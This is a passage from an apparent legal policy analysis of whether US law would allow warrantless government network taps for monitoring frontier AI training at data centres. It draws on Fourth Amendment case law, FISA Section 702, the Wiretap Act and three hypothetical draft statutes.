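Maine describes the existing law more accurately, and the Tenth Circuit took the same view in the Kansas kennel case. But the objection to tracking private use does not depend on *Jones*, and Maine accepts in its reading of *Rush* that an inspection can reach too far into parts of a property unrelated to the regulated business. A data centre with many tenants is more like a house with a day-care business in two of its rooms than a lobster boat.

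The Supreme Court denied the petition on 5 October 2026. ABC News reported in *Supreme Court declines to hear case of a lobster fisherman* (2026) that Maine may continue to track its roughly 1,200 fishermen with federal permits. The denial does not mean that the justices agreed with the First Circuit. The First Circuit's ruling binds federal courts only in Maine, Massachusetts, New Hampshire, Rhode Island and Puerto Rico, and other appeals courts may disagree.

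### Truckers' logs and charter boats

The Seventh Circuit upheld a less intrusive device in *Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Ass'n v. United States Department of Transportation* (2016), nine years before the Maine ruling. Federal law has regulated truckers' working hours since 1935, because tired drivers cause accidents. For decades drivers recorded their hours on paper, which made it easy to lie. In 2012 Congress ordered the Transportation Department to require electronic logs linked to the engine. Judge Hamilton wrote that the resulting rule covered about 3.5 million drivers. The device makes a record when the engine starts, when the driver goes on or off duty, and once an hour on the road. It gives the truck's location only to within a mile.

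The court held that trucking is closely regulated and that the rule met all three conditions. Road safety was a substantial interest, and the department estimated that the devices would save 26 lives a year. Drivers often falsified the paper logs, sometimes under pressure from their employers, so automatic records and warrantless checks were a reasonable remedy. The rules told drivers what officials could inspect, and officials had no authority to search the rest of the truck. The department also had to ensure that officials used the logs only to enforce the limits on hours.

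Hamilton treated the search as happening when an official reviews the log, not when the device makes it. Drivers and trucking companies keep the records themselves, so on this view the new rule changed little about the search. The court left open whether requiring the device was itself a search or seizure. In the Maine case, both sides treated the tracking itself as the search. The Seventh Circuit's view would help a government whose tap leaves its records with the operator until an inspector asks for them. It would help much less if the tap sent its readings straight to an agency. The truckers asked the Supreme Court to intervene, but it declined on 12 June 2017, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2017).

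A rule for charter boats in the Gulf of Mexico fared worse. It required trackers that reported a boat's position at least once an hour, including on personal trips. Owners had to pay about $3,000 for installation and $40 to $75 a month in fees, out of a typical net income of roughly $26,000 a year. In *Mexican Gulf Fishing Company v. United States Department of Commerce* (2023), the Fifth Circuit set the rule aside, but on statutory grounds. Judge Elrod's opinion held that the fisheries law, which allowed the agency to require "equipment" that helped to enforce it, did not cover the trackers. The agency had also ignored public comments that raised the Fourth Amendment, and had failed to justify the costs. Captains already had to report their trips, and the government's lawyer could not name one inaccurate report.

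The Fourth Amendment discussion in the opinion carries less weight. Elrod concluded that charter fishing is not closely regulated and wrote that the rule "very likely" violated the Fourth Amendment. But Elrod used this discussion to support a narrow reading of the fisheries law, because courts try to interpret statutes to avoid constitutional problems, and said in a footnote that the court was not deciding the Fourth Amendment question. Chief Judge Richman, one of the three judges, did not join that part of the opinion. An operator can therefore cite the case as a warning about constant tracking, but not as a ruling that it is unconstitutional.

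| | Lobster boats (*Thompson*) | Trucks (*Owner-Operator*) | Charter boats (*Mexican Gulf*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the device records | Once a minute when moving, every six hours when docked | Hourly on the road, and when the engine starts or the driver's status changes | At least once an hour |
| What it records | Time and position | Time, approximate position, engine hours, mileage, and the identity of the driver, truck and company | Position |
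| Who holds the data | A joint fisheries database | Drivers and trucking companies | The federal government, which receives each position from the boat |
| Closely regulated? | Conceded | Yes | No |
| Result | Upheld under *Burger* | Upheld under *Burger* | Struck down on statutory grounds |

The charter-boat case shows why Congress should order the tap explicitly. An AI agency that relied on a general power to require "security measures" or "records" could lose before a court reached the Fourth Amendment. The Transportation Department, by contrast, did not have to show that the benefits of truck logs exceeded their costs, because Congress had mandated the devices. The AI agency should also answer every serious privacy comment on its draft rule. In the charter-boat case, three people submitted the same short comment, and the agency's failure to address it was enough to make the rule unlawful.

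### Content, trade secrets and other tenants

A tap shares the features of these devices that most helped the government. It runs automatically, Congress can require the same model at every licensed site, and no inspector decides whom to watch on a given day. If both the agency and the developer contribute to a random sampling schedule, officials have less discretion than they had over the junkyards in *Burger*.

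A data centre sends out far more data than a lobster boat's tracker. A boat that never stopped moving would send 1,440 positions a day, or 144 kilobytes at 100 bytes each. The 200,000-chip site in the earlier example would send about 6.5 petabytes across its perimeter each day, roughly 45 billion times as much. The First Circuit stressed that Maine's trackers do not record everything done aboard the boat. A tap that copied all of a data centre's traffic would come close to recording everything done inside it.

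Hashing makes the comparison less clear. Suppose a tap selected one random minute in each hour and sent the government ten hashes for that minute. It would send 240 records a day, far fewer than the boat did. But the device would have to take in every file that crossed the link during those minutes to hash them. The government would ask a court to judge the tap by what it sends, and the operator by what it takes in. Hamilton's view that the search occurs when the data is reviewed favours the government. The approach that both sides accepted in Maine favours the operator and is the safer assumption for Congress.

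The First Circuit did not discuss Thompson's claim that his trapping locations were a trade secret. State law required Maine to keep fisheries data confidential, and a leaked location loses some of its value when the lobsters move. Model weights are worth far more, and a thief could keep using them as long as the model remained useful. A court could reasonably want stronger safeguards against leaks before accepting a tap that handles weights, even one that sends out only hashes.

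Other tenants and chatbot users are a bigger problem. Thompson had chosen to enter the industry that Maine was tracking, unlike a hospital that rents servers in the same building as an AI developer, or people who send questions to a chatbot. These tenants and users are outside the *Burger* exception, so no limit on sampling or retention would fix the problem.

### Why a warrant would not be enough

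An operator's lawyers would press hardest on why the agency cannot get a warrant, and none of the three rulings gives a good answer. The usual reason is that inspections must be a surprise, but the operator already knows about the tap, and a judge could authorise it for 30 days without revealing which minutes it would sample. Operators could also point to the law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention, which requires officials to get a warrant if the owner refuses an inspection.

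The government's best reply is that the record must have no gaps. If a judge took a week to renew a warrant, a developer could use the week for undeclared work, and the agency could never recover the missing traffic. By contrast, a hotel register or a mine shaft can still be inspected after a week's delay. The government could add that a judge would have little to assess at each renewal, because the statute would already fix the sites, the links and the schedule. This argument becomes stronger as the number of sites grows, because judges could probably manage the renewals for 40 sites but not for 1,000.

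Evidence of false reporting would also help. The Seventh Circuit accepted electronic truck logs because paper records were so unreliable. The Fifth Circuit said that an agency does not always have to prove a violation before it takes steps to detect one, but it still counted the lack of any known false report against the government. Congress could require developers to report their training runs for a year or two and have auditors check a sample. Inaccurate reports would give the government the evidence that the fisheries agency lacked, although accurate ones would make it harder to justify any tap.

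Courts also differ in how much proof they demand. In the Kansas kennel case, the Tenth Circuit required the state to show that only warrantless inspections would be effective. Congress could add a fallback clause allowing the agency to run the same taps under warrants if a court struck down the warrantless version. The programme could then continue after a defeat, but operators would cite the clause as an admission that warrants would work.

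### Seven drafting choices

The remaining choices mostly concern the third condition, although some of them also narrow what the government has to justify under the second.

1. Links. The statute should allow taps only on numbered storage links that serve the licensed machines, and require operators to keep other customers' traffic off them. This follows the approach in *Rush*, which confined inspectors to the rooms and hours of the business. Machines that answer the public's queries between training runs need a further rule. If an operator could turn off the tap by announcing that training had stopped, a secret run could continue behind the announcement. A meter that only counts traffic could keep running at those times, much as Maine's trackers report less often at the dock. Hashing would resume when the traffic rose to the level of training.

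2. Data fields. The law should list everything that may leave the device, such as the hash, the time, the amount of data it covers and the number of the link. Thompson alleged that Maine's tracker could record sound. As Frey and colleagues note, the district court rejected the claim because the record showed that the device collected only time and position. An AI agency could not reassure a court so easily, because the tap's processor has to receive the files before it can hash them. Operators should therefore have the right to inspect the device's software and to receive a copy of everything it sends.

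3. Sampling rate. The fisheries commission chose one position a minute because it needed that rate to tell a boat that was fishing from one that was travelling. An AI agency should likewise choose the lowest rate that detects the training runs it is looking for. One random minute in every clock hour would cover 1.7 per cent of the traffic. It would also be certain to catch part of any job that used the links continuously for two hours, because two hours always include one complete clock hour. The First Circuit would not insist on the lowest workable rate, but Justice Scalia complained in *Patel* that the majority had effectively required the least restrictive method, and another court might read the case that way. Congress should put a maximum rate in the statute so that officials cannot raise it for a company they dislike.

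4. Retention. Trucking companies have to keep drivers' logs for six months. Keeping all of a data centre's traffic for that long would be much more intrusive, and it is unnecessary. The device could reveal which minute it had sampled at the end of each hour. The operator would then keep the files for that minute until the check was complete and could delete its copy of the remaining traffic. The agency would delete hashes that matched within a few days. Without such a limit, officials could search old records for reasons that nobody had in mind when the developer took its licence. The Supreme Court had a similar concern about stored location data in *Carpenter* and *Chatrie*.

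5. Access. Sealed computers at the site should compare the hashes with the developer's declared files, and only named inspectors should receive the results. If the files do not match, an inspector should need a warrant before reading them, unless the developer consents. By then the government has no urgent need to act alone, because the hash would expose any later change to the file, and the law can treat deletion as a violation in itself. Under *Patel*, officers who can secure the evidence in this way have little excuse for not going to a judge.

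6. Secondary use. The truck-log statute requires the Transportation Department to ensure that officials use the logs only to enforce the rules on hours. The *Burger* test does not impose such a limit automatically. In *Burger* itself, the Supreme Court allowed prosecutors to use evidence of theft that officers had found during a regulatory inspection. An AI law should therefore forbid the agency to share tap records with prosecutors or intelligence agencies without a court order, and should forbid any disclosure to a developer's competitors. These limits would help to show a court that the search has a defined scope.

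7. Audit. An independent auditor should check that each device followed its schedule, that nobody altered its software, and how often it raised a false alarm at an honest site. Truck logs have to preserve the original entry when someone edits it, and tap records should do the same. The auditor should examine the operators too. In 2011 the Seventh Circuit struck down an earlier rule on electronic truck logs because the agency had barely considered whether employers would use the devices to harass drivers. A cloud company that trains its own models could similarly misuse the files it keeps for the government's checks to study a rival that rents its machines. The law should forbid this, and the auditor should review the company's access logs to make sure that it complies.

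## Relying on special needs or national security

If the courts refuse to treat frontier training as a closely regulated industry, the government can still defend a warrantless tap by arguing that preventing an AI catastrophe is a "special need" separate from ordinary policing, or that the tap protects national security. Neither argument is likely to support permanent monitoring of American developers, although each could support narrower monitoring.

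### Drug tests after train accidents

The special-needs exception applies when the government has a purpose beyond normal law enforcement and requiring a warrant or probable cause would be impracticable. A court then weighs the government's interest against the intrusion on privacy. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989). The Federal Railroad Administration had evidence that alcohol and drugs had contributed to serious train accidents. Its rules required railways to take blood and urine samples from crews after major accidents, and allowed them to give breath and urine tests to workers who broke certain safety rules. Railway unions sued because the rules did not require suspicion that a particular worker was impaired.

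The Court upheld the rules by seven votes to two. It thought a warrant would add little, because the rules already fixed when a test took place and what it covered, so a judge would have almost no facts to assess. The body also clears alcohol at a steady rate, so evidence would disappear while a supervisor sought a warrant. Requiring suspicion was impractical too, since an impaired worker can cause many deaths before anyone notices signs of impairment, and it is hard to tell who was at fault in the confusion after a crash. The workers also had a lower expectation of privacy, because they had joined an industry with pervasive safety regulation.

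Much of this applies to a tap, which could also run on a fixed schedule and record evidence that would otherwise disappear. A dangerous training run may show no outward sign either. But the point about pervasive regulation doesn't help a government that has already failed to prove that data centres are closely regulated. The railway tests also followed an accident or a broken rule, whereas a tap runs all day at companies that have done nothing wrong.

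*Patel* is a bigger obstacle. The Supreme Court was willing to assume that Los Angeles' checks of hotel registers served a special need, and it still required precompliance review. An operator could therefore lose the argument about the tap's purpose and still have a right to a hearing before it complies. The government could reply that unrecorded traffic would be lost before a hearing, but Congress could order the operator to keep the files from perimeter and storage links until a judge had ruled. The government's argument is stronger for the links between chips, whose traffic is too large to store.

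### A drug checkpoint and a maternity ward

In 1998, police in Indianapolis stopped 1,161 vehicles at six roadblocks and walked a drug-sniffing dog around them. They made 104 arrests, 55 of them for drug crimes. In *Indianapolis v. Edmond* (2000), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the stops were unconstitutional because their primary purpose was to find evidence of ordinary crime. It had earlier allowed checkpoints for drunk drivers, who are an immediate danger to everyone on the road. The Court accepted that drugs do enormous damage, but wrote that "the gravity of the threat alone cannot be dispositive". The city also argued that its officers checked licences, but the Court answered that if that were enough, police could justify a roadblock for almost any purpose by adding a licence check.

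*Ferguson v. City of Charleston* (2001) followed a few months later. A public hospital in South Carolina tested pregnant patients whom it suspected of using cocaine and passed positive results to the police, who used the threat of arrest to push the women into treatment. Ten women sued after being arrested. The hospital said it wanted to protect mothers and babies. The Court accepted that this may have been the ultimate goal, but held that the immediate objective was to produce evidence for the police. If judges looked only at ultimate goals, almost any search would pass. Police and prosecutors helped run the policy, which set out a chain of custody for the samples and the criminal charges for each stage of pregnancy. Apart from addiction treatment, the policy did not change the patients' medical care.

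Justice Kennedy agreed with the result but not with the distinction, because nearly every search, including the railway tests, has the immediate purpose of collecting evidence. He agreed with the result because arrests and prosecutions were an integral part of the programme.

### A tap whose findings could lead to prison

Kennedy's point matters because an AI tap would collect evidence that a developer had broken a rule, and a court would want to know how that evidence is used. In *Skinner*, the U.S. Supreme Court left open whether routine use of the samples in prosecutions would suggest that the safety programme was a pretext. *Edmond* allows officials to act on evidence of an unrelated crime that they come across during a lawful stop. An occasional prosecution should therefore not make a tap programme unconstitutional, but regularly referring cases to the Justice Department might.

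The line between safety and law enforcement would be hard to draw under the July text of the *FRONTIER Act*, which would make it a crime to wilfully ignore an order suspending work on a dangerous model. A tap that checked whether the work had stopped would serve an urgent safety purpose, much like taking a drunk driver off the road, but every failed check would also be evidence of a serious crime. The government would have its strongest case if it responded to a failed check first by stopping the run, and if prosecutors had no part in designing the programme or choosing the sites.

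Some choices that would help the government's other arguments would hurt this one. Making unlicensed training a crime would strengthen the comparison between a yes-or-no tap and a drug-sniffing dog, but it would also make the tap look like the Indianapolis roadblocks. The tap's signed records resemble the chain of custody that counted against the hospital, so an agency should explain in its rules why it needs those records for regulation, for example to settle disputes about false alarms.

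Some authority supports treating catastrophe prevention as a special need. After bombers killed 52 people on London's transport network in July 2005, New York police began searching bags at subway stations. The Second Circuit upheld the searches in *MacWade v. Kelly* (2006) without requiring evidence of a specific threat to the subway. That part of the ruling would help a government worried about AI, but the limits on the searches would not. Officers could open only containers large enough to hold a bomb, could not read written material, and had to let people leave if they refused. A perimeter tap takes in a great deal of written material, and a developer can refuse it only by shutting the site.

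The closest AI equivalent of the railway rules on testing after accidents would be a check of network records after a serious incident. Congress could require operators to keep hashes of their outgoing traffic for 30 days and let an agency check them only after an incident such as the July break-in at Hugging Face. The trigger would be objective, and most operators would never face a check. Such a rule could help investigators trace an attack but would not reveal a secret training run. It might not need the special-needs exception, because an agency could usually subpoena records that the operator already holds.

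### Wiretaps without a judge in the *Keith* case

The government's other argument is that frontier AI is a national security matter. The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. United States District Court* (1972), known as the *Keith* case after the trial judge, shows that this argument is weak when the target is domestic. The government had accused a man named Plamondon of bombing a CIA office in Ann Arbor, Michigan. Its agents had overheard him on wiretaps that the Attorney General had approved, without going to a judge, to protect the country from domestic organisations seeking to subvert the government.

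The government made three arguments that an AI agency would probably repeat. It said that it was gathering intelligence rather than building a criminal case, that judges could not evaluate such complex threats, and that telling judges about the threats risked leaks. The Court rejected all three, and no justice dissented. The Court said that judges already handled wiretap applications in espionage cases, and that if officials could not explain a threat to a judge, there might be no probable cause. It also feared that officials would use an idea as vague as domestic security to watch their critics. Justice Douglas, concurring, cited figures showing that listening devices ran for an average of 78 to 209 days without a court order, compared with 13 days with one.

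The Court described a domestic organisation, without trying to define it precisely, as a group of American citizens with no significant connection to a foreign power. An American company training a model in Texas is much closer to that description than to a foreign power, even if it has foreign staff and investors.

In *Keith*, the Court said that Congress could set different standards for domestic security warrants than for criminal wiretaps, including a different showing of probable cause, a specially designated court and looser time limits. It quoted *Camara*, the housing-inspection case, in support. Congress could try the same approach for compute monitoring. One federal court could review the programme's sampling and deletion rules each year and approve the list of sites, which would avoid thousands of separate applications. Operators would reply that a single yearly hearing gives each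 site too little scrutiny, and *Berger*'s objection to long surveillance on one showing of probable cause would support them. Even so, national security is a more promising argument for this kind of warrant than for monitoring without a judge's approval.

### The exception for foreign intelligence

In *Keith*, the Supreme Court left open whether the government needs a warrant to watch foreign powers and their agents, and it has never settled the matter. The most useful ruling comes from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review, which hears appeals from the secret court that supervises intelligence surveillance. A temporary 2007 law let officials order communications companies to help collect the messages of people believed to be abroad. One company, later identified as Yahoo, refused, arguing that the orders violated its customers' Fourth Amendment rights.

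In *In re Directives* (2008), the court let Yahoo argue on its customers' behalf because the law allowed a provider to challenge an order's legality. An AI law could include a similar clause, which would partly solve the problem that users can't challenge a tap they never learn about. But Yahoo lost. The court held that the government needs no warrant when it seeks foreign intelligence for national security and directs the surveillance at foreign powers or their agents whom it reasonably believes to be outside the United States. Drawing on the special-needs cases, the court reasoned that the surveillance's purpose went beyond crime control and that applying for warrants would make it slower and less secret. The surveillance still had to be reasonable, and the court relied on the government's safeguards, which included limits on keeping and sharing Americans' information.

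An agency could not apply this exception to American developers by arguing that competition with China makes every frontier training run a foreign-policy matter. In *Zweibon v. Mitchell* (1975), the government had tapped the Jewish Defense League, an American group whose actions against Soviet officials threatened relations with Moscow. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. required a warrant because the group was neither an agent of a foreign power nor working with one. Monitoring an American developer to reassure China under a treaty would have the same weakness, even if the NSA did it, because the target would still be domestic despite the foreign purpose.

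### Splitters on the internet backbone

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), added in 2008, is the closest working precedent for an AI tap. It lets intelligence agencies target people abroad who are not "US persons" (mainly citizens, permanent residents and American companies). As the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains, no court approves each target. Instead, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence send the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court a certification with rules for choosing targets, protecting Americans' information and searching the data collected. The court can approve the certification for up to a year. The agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), and they designate targets by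 identifiers such as email addresses and telephone numbers.

Officials then send directives to the companies whose help they need. A company can contest a directive in the surveillance court, but one that defies a valid directive faces fines of $250,000 a day or more, according to the Brennan Center for Justice, a research and advocacy group.

Email and cloud companies hand over most of the data. The NSA collects the rest from the backbone, the high-capacity cables and switches that join the internet's main networks. This is called upstream collection, and the companies that run the backbone have to help. One filter discards communications that appear to be entirely domestic, and a second searches what remains for the targets' identifiers. In 2006 Mark Klein, a retired AT&T technician, described how splitters in a San Francisco building copied light from the company's fibre-optic cables and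 sent it to a locked room. Klein's account concerned an earlier programme, but a passive AI tap would also use splitters.

In 2011 the surveillance court found that the NSA's filtering had failed to keep tens of thousands of wholly domestic communications a year out of upstream collection, partly because some messages travel in bundles. It held that the NSA's rules for handling those communications violated the Fourth Amendment, and the agency had to tighten them. If an AI agency promised to filter out other tenants' traffic, a court would probably ask for the filter's error rates.

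Courts have said little in public about whether copying and filtering everybody else's traffic is itself a search. AT&T customers and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, both sued over backbone surveillance, but their cases ended without a ruling on that question, largely because the government invoked state secrets. The government would struggle to make the same claim about a tap that Congress had ordered in a public statute.

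### Americans' messages and later searches

When an American writes to a target, the agencies collect that message too and call this incidental collection. Courts have accepted the collection more readily than what officials later do with the messages. FBI agents arrested Agron Hasbajrami, an Albanian living in Brooklyn, at a New York airport in 2011 as he prepared to fly to Turkey. Prosecutors did not tell him that some of their evidence came from Section 702 until after he had pleaded guilty to trying to support terrorists.

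In *United States v. Hasbajrami* (2019), the Second Circuit held that the incidental collection was lawful, because the government does not need a warrant to target a foreigner abroad and does not come to need one merely because someone in the United States joins the conversation. The Ninth and Tenth Circuits have reached similar results. But the Second Circuit treated a later search of the stored messages for a particular American as a separate Fourth Amendment event that must itself be reasonable, and it sent the case back to find out what searches officials had run. In a ruling published in January 2025, the district court held that the warrantless searches for Hasbajrami's communications had violated the Fourth Amendment, but it refused to exclude the evidence because officials had relied on the existing rules in good faith.

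A district court's ruling doesn't bind other courts, and these cases concern people who wrote to foreign targets. Their reasoning still poses a difficulty for any tap that builds an archive. Even if a judge accepted the original copying, the agency might need a new justification each time it searched the archive for a particular developer or user. This is a strong reason to delete matching hashes within days.

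Officials can also run a very large number of searches when they approve their own. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* reports that the FBI ran 119,383 searches for Americans' data in 2022. The figure fell to 5,518 in 2024, the year Congress wrote the bureau's internal approval procedures into law, and rose to 7,413 in 2025.

### Why the 2024 law covered data centres

Before 2024, Section 702 applied mainly to telephone companies, email services, cloud providers and other communication businesses. A company that only rents out floor space, power and cooling did not clearly qualify, even though its customers' servers might hold a target's messages. In 2022 the surveillance court ruled that a company resisting a directive fell outside the law's definition of a service provider, and the review court agreed the next year. The company's business is redacted in the published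 opinions, but the *New York Times* reported in April 2024 that the dispute was about a data centre.

Congress responded that month when it renewed Section 702 for two years. It extended the law to any other service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, or might do so. It exempted places such as hotels, homes and restaurants, but on its face the new wording could still cover an office landlord or a firm that repairs routers. Critics argued that it could dramatically expand surveillance, CyberScoop reported. The Justice Department promised to use the new wording only for the type of company in the court dispute. Senator Warner, who then chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, accepted that the wording needed narrowing, but a narrower version never became law. Campaigners still want Congress to revise it, as EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire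 After House Votes Against Extension* shows.

Under the 2024 definition, officials could order the owner of a data-centre building to give them access to a cable, even if the owner never handles its tenants' data. But the definition did not change whom the government may target, which is the main difficulty for compute monitoring.

### A repealed law that still operates

Section 702 can no longer provide new authority because it lapsed on 12 June 2026, along with the rest of its title of FISA, including the provider definition. Congress had postponed its expiry twice in April, as The Washington Times (2026) reported, while members argued about Americans' privacy. Collection continues because existing orders and directives remain valid until they expire, and companies that obey them keep their protection from lawsuits. The surveillance court reportedly approved the current certification in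 March 2026, and the Brennan Center calculates that collection can run until 17 March 2027.

Members of both parties want to restore the law before the new Congress takes office. Warner and Representative Jim Himes are among the Democrats pressing for this (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). One plan is to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*), but negotiators had not settled this by 18 November. The Congressional Research Service describes two rival proposals from earlier in the year. H.R. 8035 would extend the law unchanged, while S. 3893 would require warrants for searches of Americans' data and narrow the provider definition. If Congress does not restore the law before March, the government will generally have to return to Title I of FISA,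 under which a judge approves each target after finding probable cause that it is a foreign power or an agent of one.

An AI agency planning to use Section 702 in December 2026 would therefore be relying on a repealed law whose orders expire in just over three months.

### Foreign tenants and American developers

Suppose a Chinese AI company rents chips in Virginia and runs them from its offices in Shanghai. Section 702 fits this case well while the existing orders last, provided the agencies expect to obtain foreign intelligence. The tenant is not a US person, it works from abroad, and an American company holds its data. Directives can reach stored files as well as messages in transit. Whether they can reach data moving between the tenant's own chips is less certain, because the law was written for communications and gradients are not messages in any ordinary sense.

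None of this applies to an American developer training a model in Texas. A company incorporated in the United States normally counts as a US person, so the agencies may not target it. They also may not target a foreign customer as a pretext for reaching the developer, or deliberately collect communications when they know everyone involved is in the United States. Traffic between a developer's storage and its chips never leaves the building, and the NSA's first filter on the backbone is meant to discard domestic traffic.

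Section 702 also differs in method, because the government starts with a particular foreign target and looks for that target's data, whereas it would use compute-monitoring taps to sample every large site without suspecting any of them. The courts that upheld Section 702 relied heavily on the targets being foreigners abroad. Without that limit, the government would have to follow the domestic rules in *Keith*.

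| Who is using the compute | Could Section 702 apply while its orders last? | Main alternative |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign company working from abroad | Yes, to obtain foreign intelligence | A Title I order, if it is a foreign power or an agent of one |
| A foreign company's engineers working in the United States | No, because they are not abroad | A Title I order, on the same condition |
| A foreign company's American subsidiary | Normally no, because it counts as a US person | A Title I order if it is secretly working for a foreign power; otherwise a warrant or a regulatory inspection |
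| An American developer with foreign users | Only for the communications of users who are targets | A warrant or a regulatory inspection for the developer's own training |
| An American developer training its own model | No | A warrant or a regulatory inspection |

FISA also allows some surveillance without a court order. The President, acting through the Attorney General, can authorise the collection of technical intelligence for up to a year from property that a foreign power openly and exclusively controls, if the surveillance is unlikely to pick up Americans' communications. A server hall that a foreign government openly ran for its own use might qualify, but a commercial data centre where that government rented a few racks would not, because the operator and the other tenants would share control of the building.

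## Three draft laws and how a challenge to each would run

Consider three invented statutes that would let the federal government monitor compute in different ways.

Draft A would have an agency install taps at every data centre with a power demand above 100 megawatts and copy all the traffic, without a warrant. An operator that refused would pay a daily fine.

Draft B would require a licence for any site that trains frontier models. Every licensed site would have perimeter taps, but the headers and hashes they record would stay in the building. Each quarter the agency would pick 300 one-minute intervals at random. Inspectors would look at the headers for those minutes, and sealed computers would compare the hashes with the operator's files. Before reading any content, an official would have to get a warrant or let the operator contest the demand before a neutral decision-maker.

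Draft C would require operators to report large uses of compute, using records they already keep for business. The agency could install a tap only under a warrant for a named site.

The outcomes in the table are predictions, because no court has ruled on a law like any of these. The prediction for Draft B is the least certain.

| | Draft A | Draft B | Draft C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sues first | A cloud operator, before the tap arrives | A licensee whose site also answers the public's queries | Operators or their trade association over the reports; the named site's operator or tenant over a warrant |
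| Is there a search? | Yes, of operators, tenants and users | Probably, of the operator and of anyone whose readable data the device hashes | Probably not of tenants when operators report totals; yes when a tap goes in |
| Government's best legal basis | Special needs | Closely regulated industry | A limited reporting duty, and a warrant for the tap |
| Strongest objection | It copies the public's messages with no prior review | Users and unrelated tenants never accepted a licence | Reports could grow into inspections of customers' work |
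| Likely result | Struck down as written | Narrowly upheld at sites used only for training | Upheld |
| Fact that would reverse it | An attack in progress, and then only for a few days at the sites involved | Public queries crossing the tapped links | A duty to examine tenants' jobs to complete the report |

### The Wiretap Act and the pen-register statute

A tap can satisfy the Fourth Amendment and still break federal criminal law. Under the Wiretap Act, anyone who intercepts the contents of an electronic communication risks up to five years in prison unless an exception applies. The Act defines "electronic communication" to include almost any transfer of data over a wire or fibre system that affects interstate commerce. A chatbot prompt qualifies, but files moving from storage to chips inside one building may not. Federal judges have disagreed about a similar case, in which software records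 the signals between a keyboard and its computer.

Hashing does not clearly avoid the Act. Interception means acquiring contents with a device, and a hashing tap takes in the contents before it discards them. In 2013 a federal judge in California let Gmail users pursue a claim that Google had intercepted their email by scanning it, although software did the scanning.

An operator that hosted an unauthorised tap could also face civil suits, in which a court may award each victim at least $10,000. For a million users, that comes to $10 billion. Good-faith reliance on a statute is a complete defence, but an operator would still want clear authority before it allowed a tap.

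Headers fall under the pen-register statute, which Congress passed in 1986, seven years after *Smith v. Maryland*. It forbids anyone to install, without a court order, a device that records routing or addressing information, with exceptions for companies running their own networks. To get an ordinary order, a government lawyer must certify that the information is relevant to an ongoing criminal investigation. An agency checking compliance with a licence has no such investigation. Without new legislation, a header-only tap would therefore be illegal even if it were not a search under the Fourth Amendment.

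The reports in Draft C raise a problem under a third statute, the Stored Communications Act, which limits what cloud companies may tell the government about their customers.

Each draft should therefore name these statutes and state exactly which monitoring is exempt from them. Courts are slow to conclude that a new law has repealed part of an old one without saying so, and they have refused to read sweeping surveillance powers into general wording. In *ACLU v. Clapper* (2015), the Second Circuit held that a law allowing the government to demand records relevant to an authorised investigation did not authorise the NSA's bulk collection of telephone records. The court did not decide the Fourth Amendment question. The charter-boat tracking requirement failed in court for a similar reason.

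Operators would probably also argue that mandatory reports are compelled speech and that a permanent device on their cable is a taking of property that requires compensation.

### Who can sue over Draft A

A federal court can hear a challenge only from someone with standing, meaning someone the law injures or is about to injure and whom a ruling would help. Standing is hard to prove when the monitoring is secret. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), in which lawyers, journalists and human-rights groups challenged Section 702 the day it became law in 2008. They regularly phoned and emailed people abroad whom they thought the government was likely to target.

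The Court held by five votes to four that the plaintiffs lacked standing, because a threatened injury must be "certainly impending". Their claimed injury depended on five guesses: that the government would target their contacts, use Section 702 to do so, get the surveillance court's approval, succeed in intercepting the communications, and pick up the plaintiffs' own conversations. Some plaintiffs had spent money to avoid surveillance, such as by travelling to meet people in person, but the Court said that people cannot create standing by spending money out of fear. Justice Breyer dissented because he thought interception was as likely as most future events that people predict using common sense. The government had already intercepted the communications of one lawyer's client under the earlier law, including some 10,000 telephone calls.

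Under Draft A, users would not have to make most of those guesses. The majority stressed that Section 702 "at most authorizes" surveillance, whereas Draft A requires a tap at every covered site, with no judge to approve it and no list of targets. Users would mainly have to show that their messages pass through one of those sites. They seldom know which data centre handles their questions, but the developer could tell the court. If the government kept the list of sites secret, users would have to guess again. The ACLU had standing in the telephone-records case because a leaked court order showed that the NSA was collecting records from its telephone company.

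An operator has no such difficulty, because the agency must order the operator to host the device. The U.S. Supreme Court pointed out in *Clapper* that a company told to assist with Section 702 surveillance could challenge the directive.

The operator also doesn't have to refuse the tap and run up fines before it sues. In *Abbott Laboratories v. Gardner* (1967), the Supreme Court let drug companies challenge a labelling rule before the government enforced it, because they had to choose between changing their labels at great expense and risking serious penalties. An operator facing a daily fine is in the same position.

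### Striking down Draft A as written

The operator would bring a facial challenge, which attacks the statute itself. An as-applied challenge attacks only what the government did, or plans to do, to one party. Under the strictest version of the facial test, the challenger must show that the law is unconstitutional in every application. Los Angeles argued in *Patel* that no law allowing warrantless searches could fail this test, because a warrant, an emergency or the owner's consent would always make some searches lawful. The Court answered that those searches do not count, because officers would not need the statute to carry them out. A *Harvard Law Review* comment (2015) found the decision surprising, given how often the justices had recently discouraged facial challenges.

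This reasoning would defeat Draft A. The draft's only practical effect is to authorise taps where the agency has no warrant, no consent and no emergency, and it gives operators no hearing. The government could argue that a tap is reasonable at a covered site that only trains models, but without a licensing scheme the site's operator is no more closely regulated than a hotel.

Draft A's threshold would also weaken the special-needs argument. The 29,000-chip training run in the earlier example needed about 40 megawatts, so a developer could do it at a site that Draft A does not cover. Yet the agency would copy the traffic of a 120-megawatt data centre that hosted only online shops and films. Senator Warner's data-centre bill also covers sites that do no AI work, as King & Spalding note, but that matters much less because the bill requires only electricity and water figures.

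Clear wording helps the challenger because, as the Court explained in *Patel*, facial challenges usually fail when nobody can tell what a statute authorises. If Draft A required only "appropriate network monitoring", a judge might wait to see what the agency installed. But such vague wording would also make it harder for the agency to show that Congress had authorised the tap.

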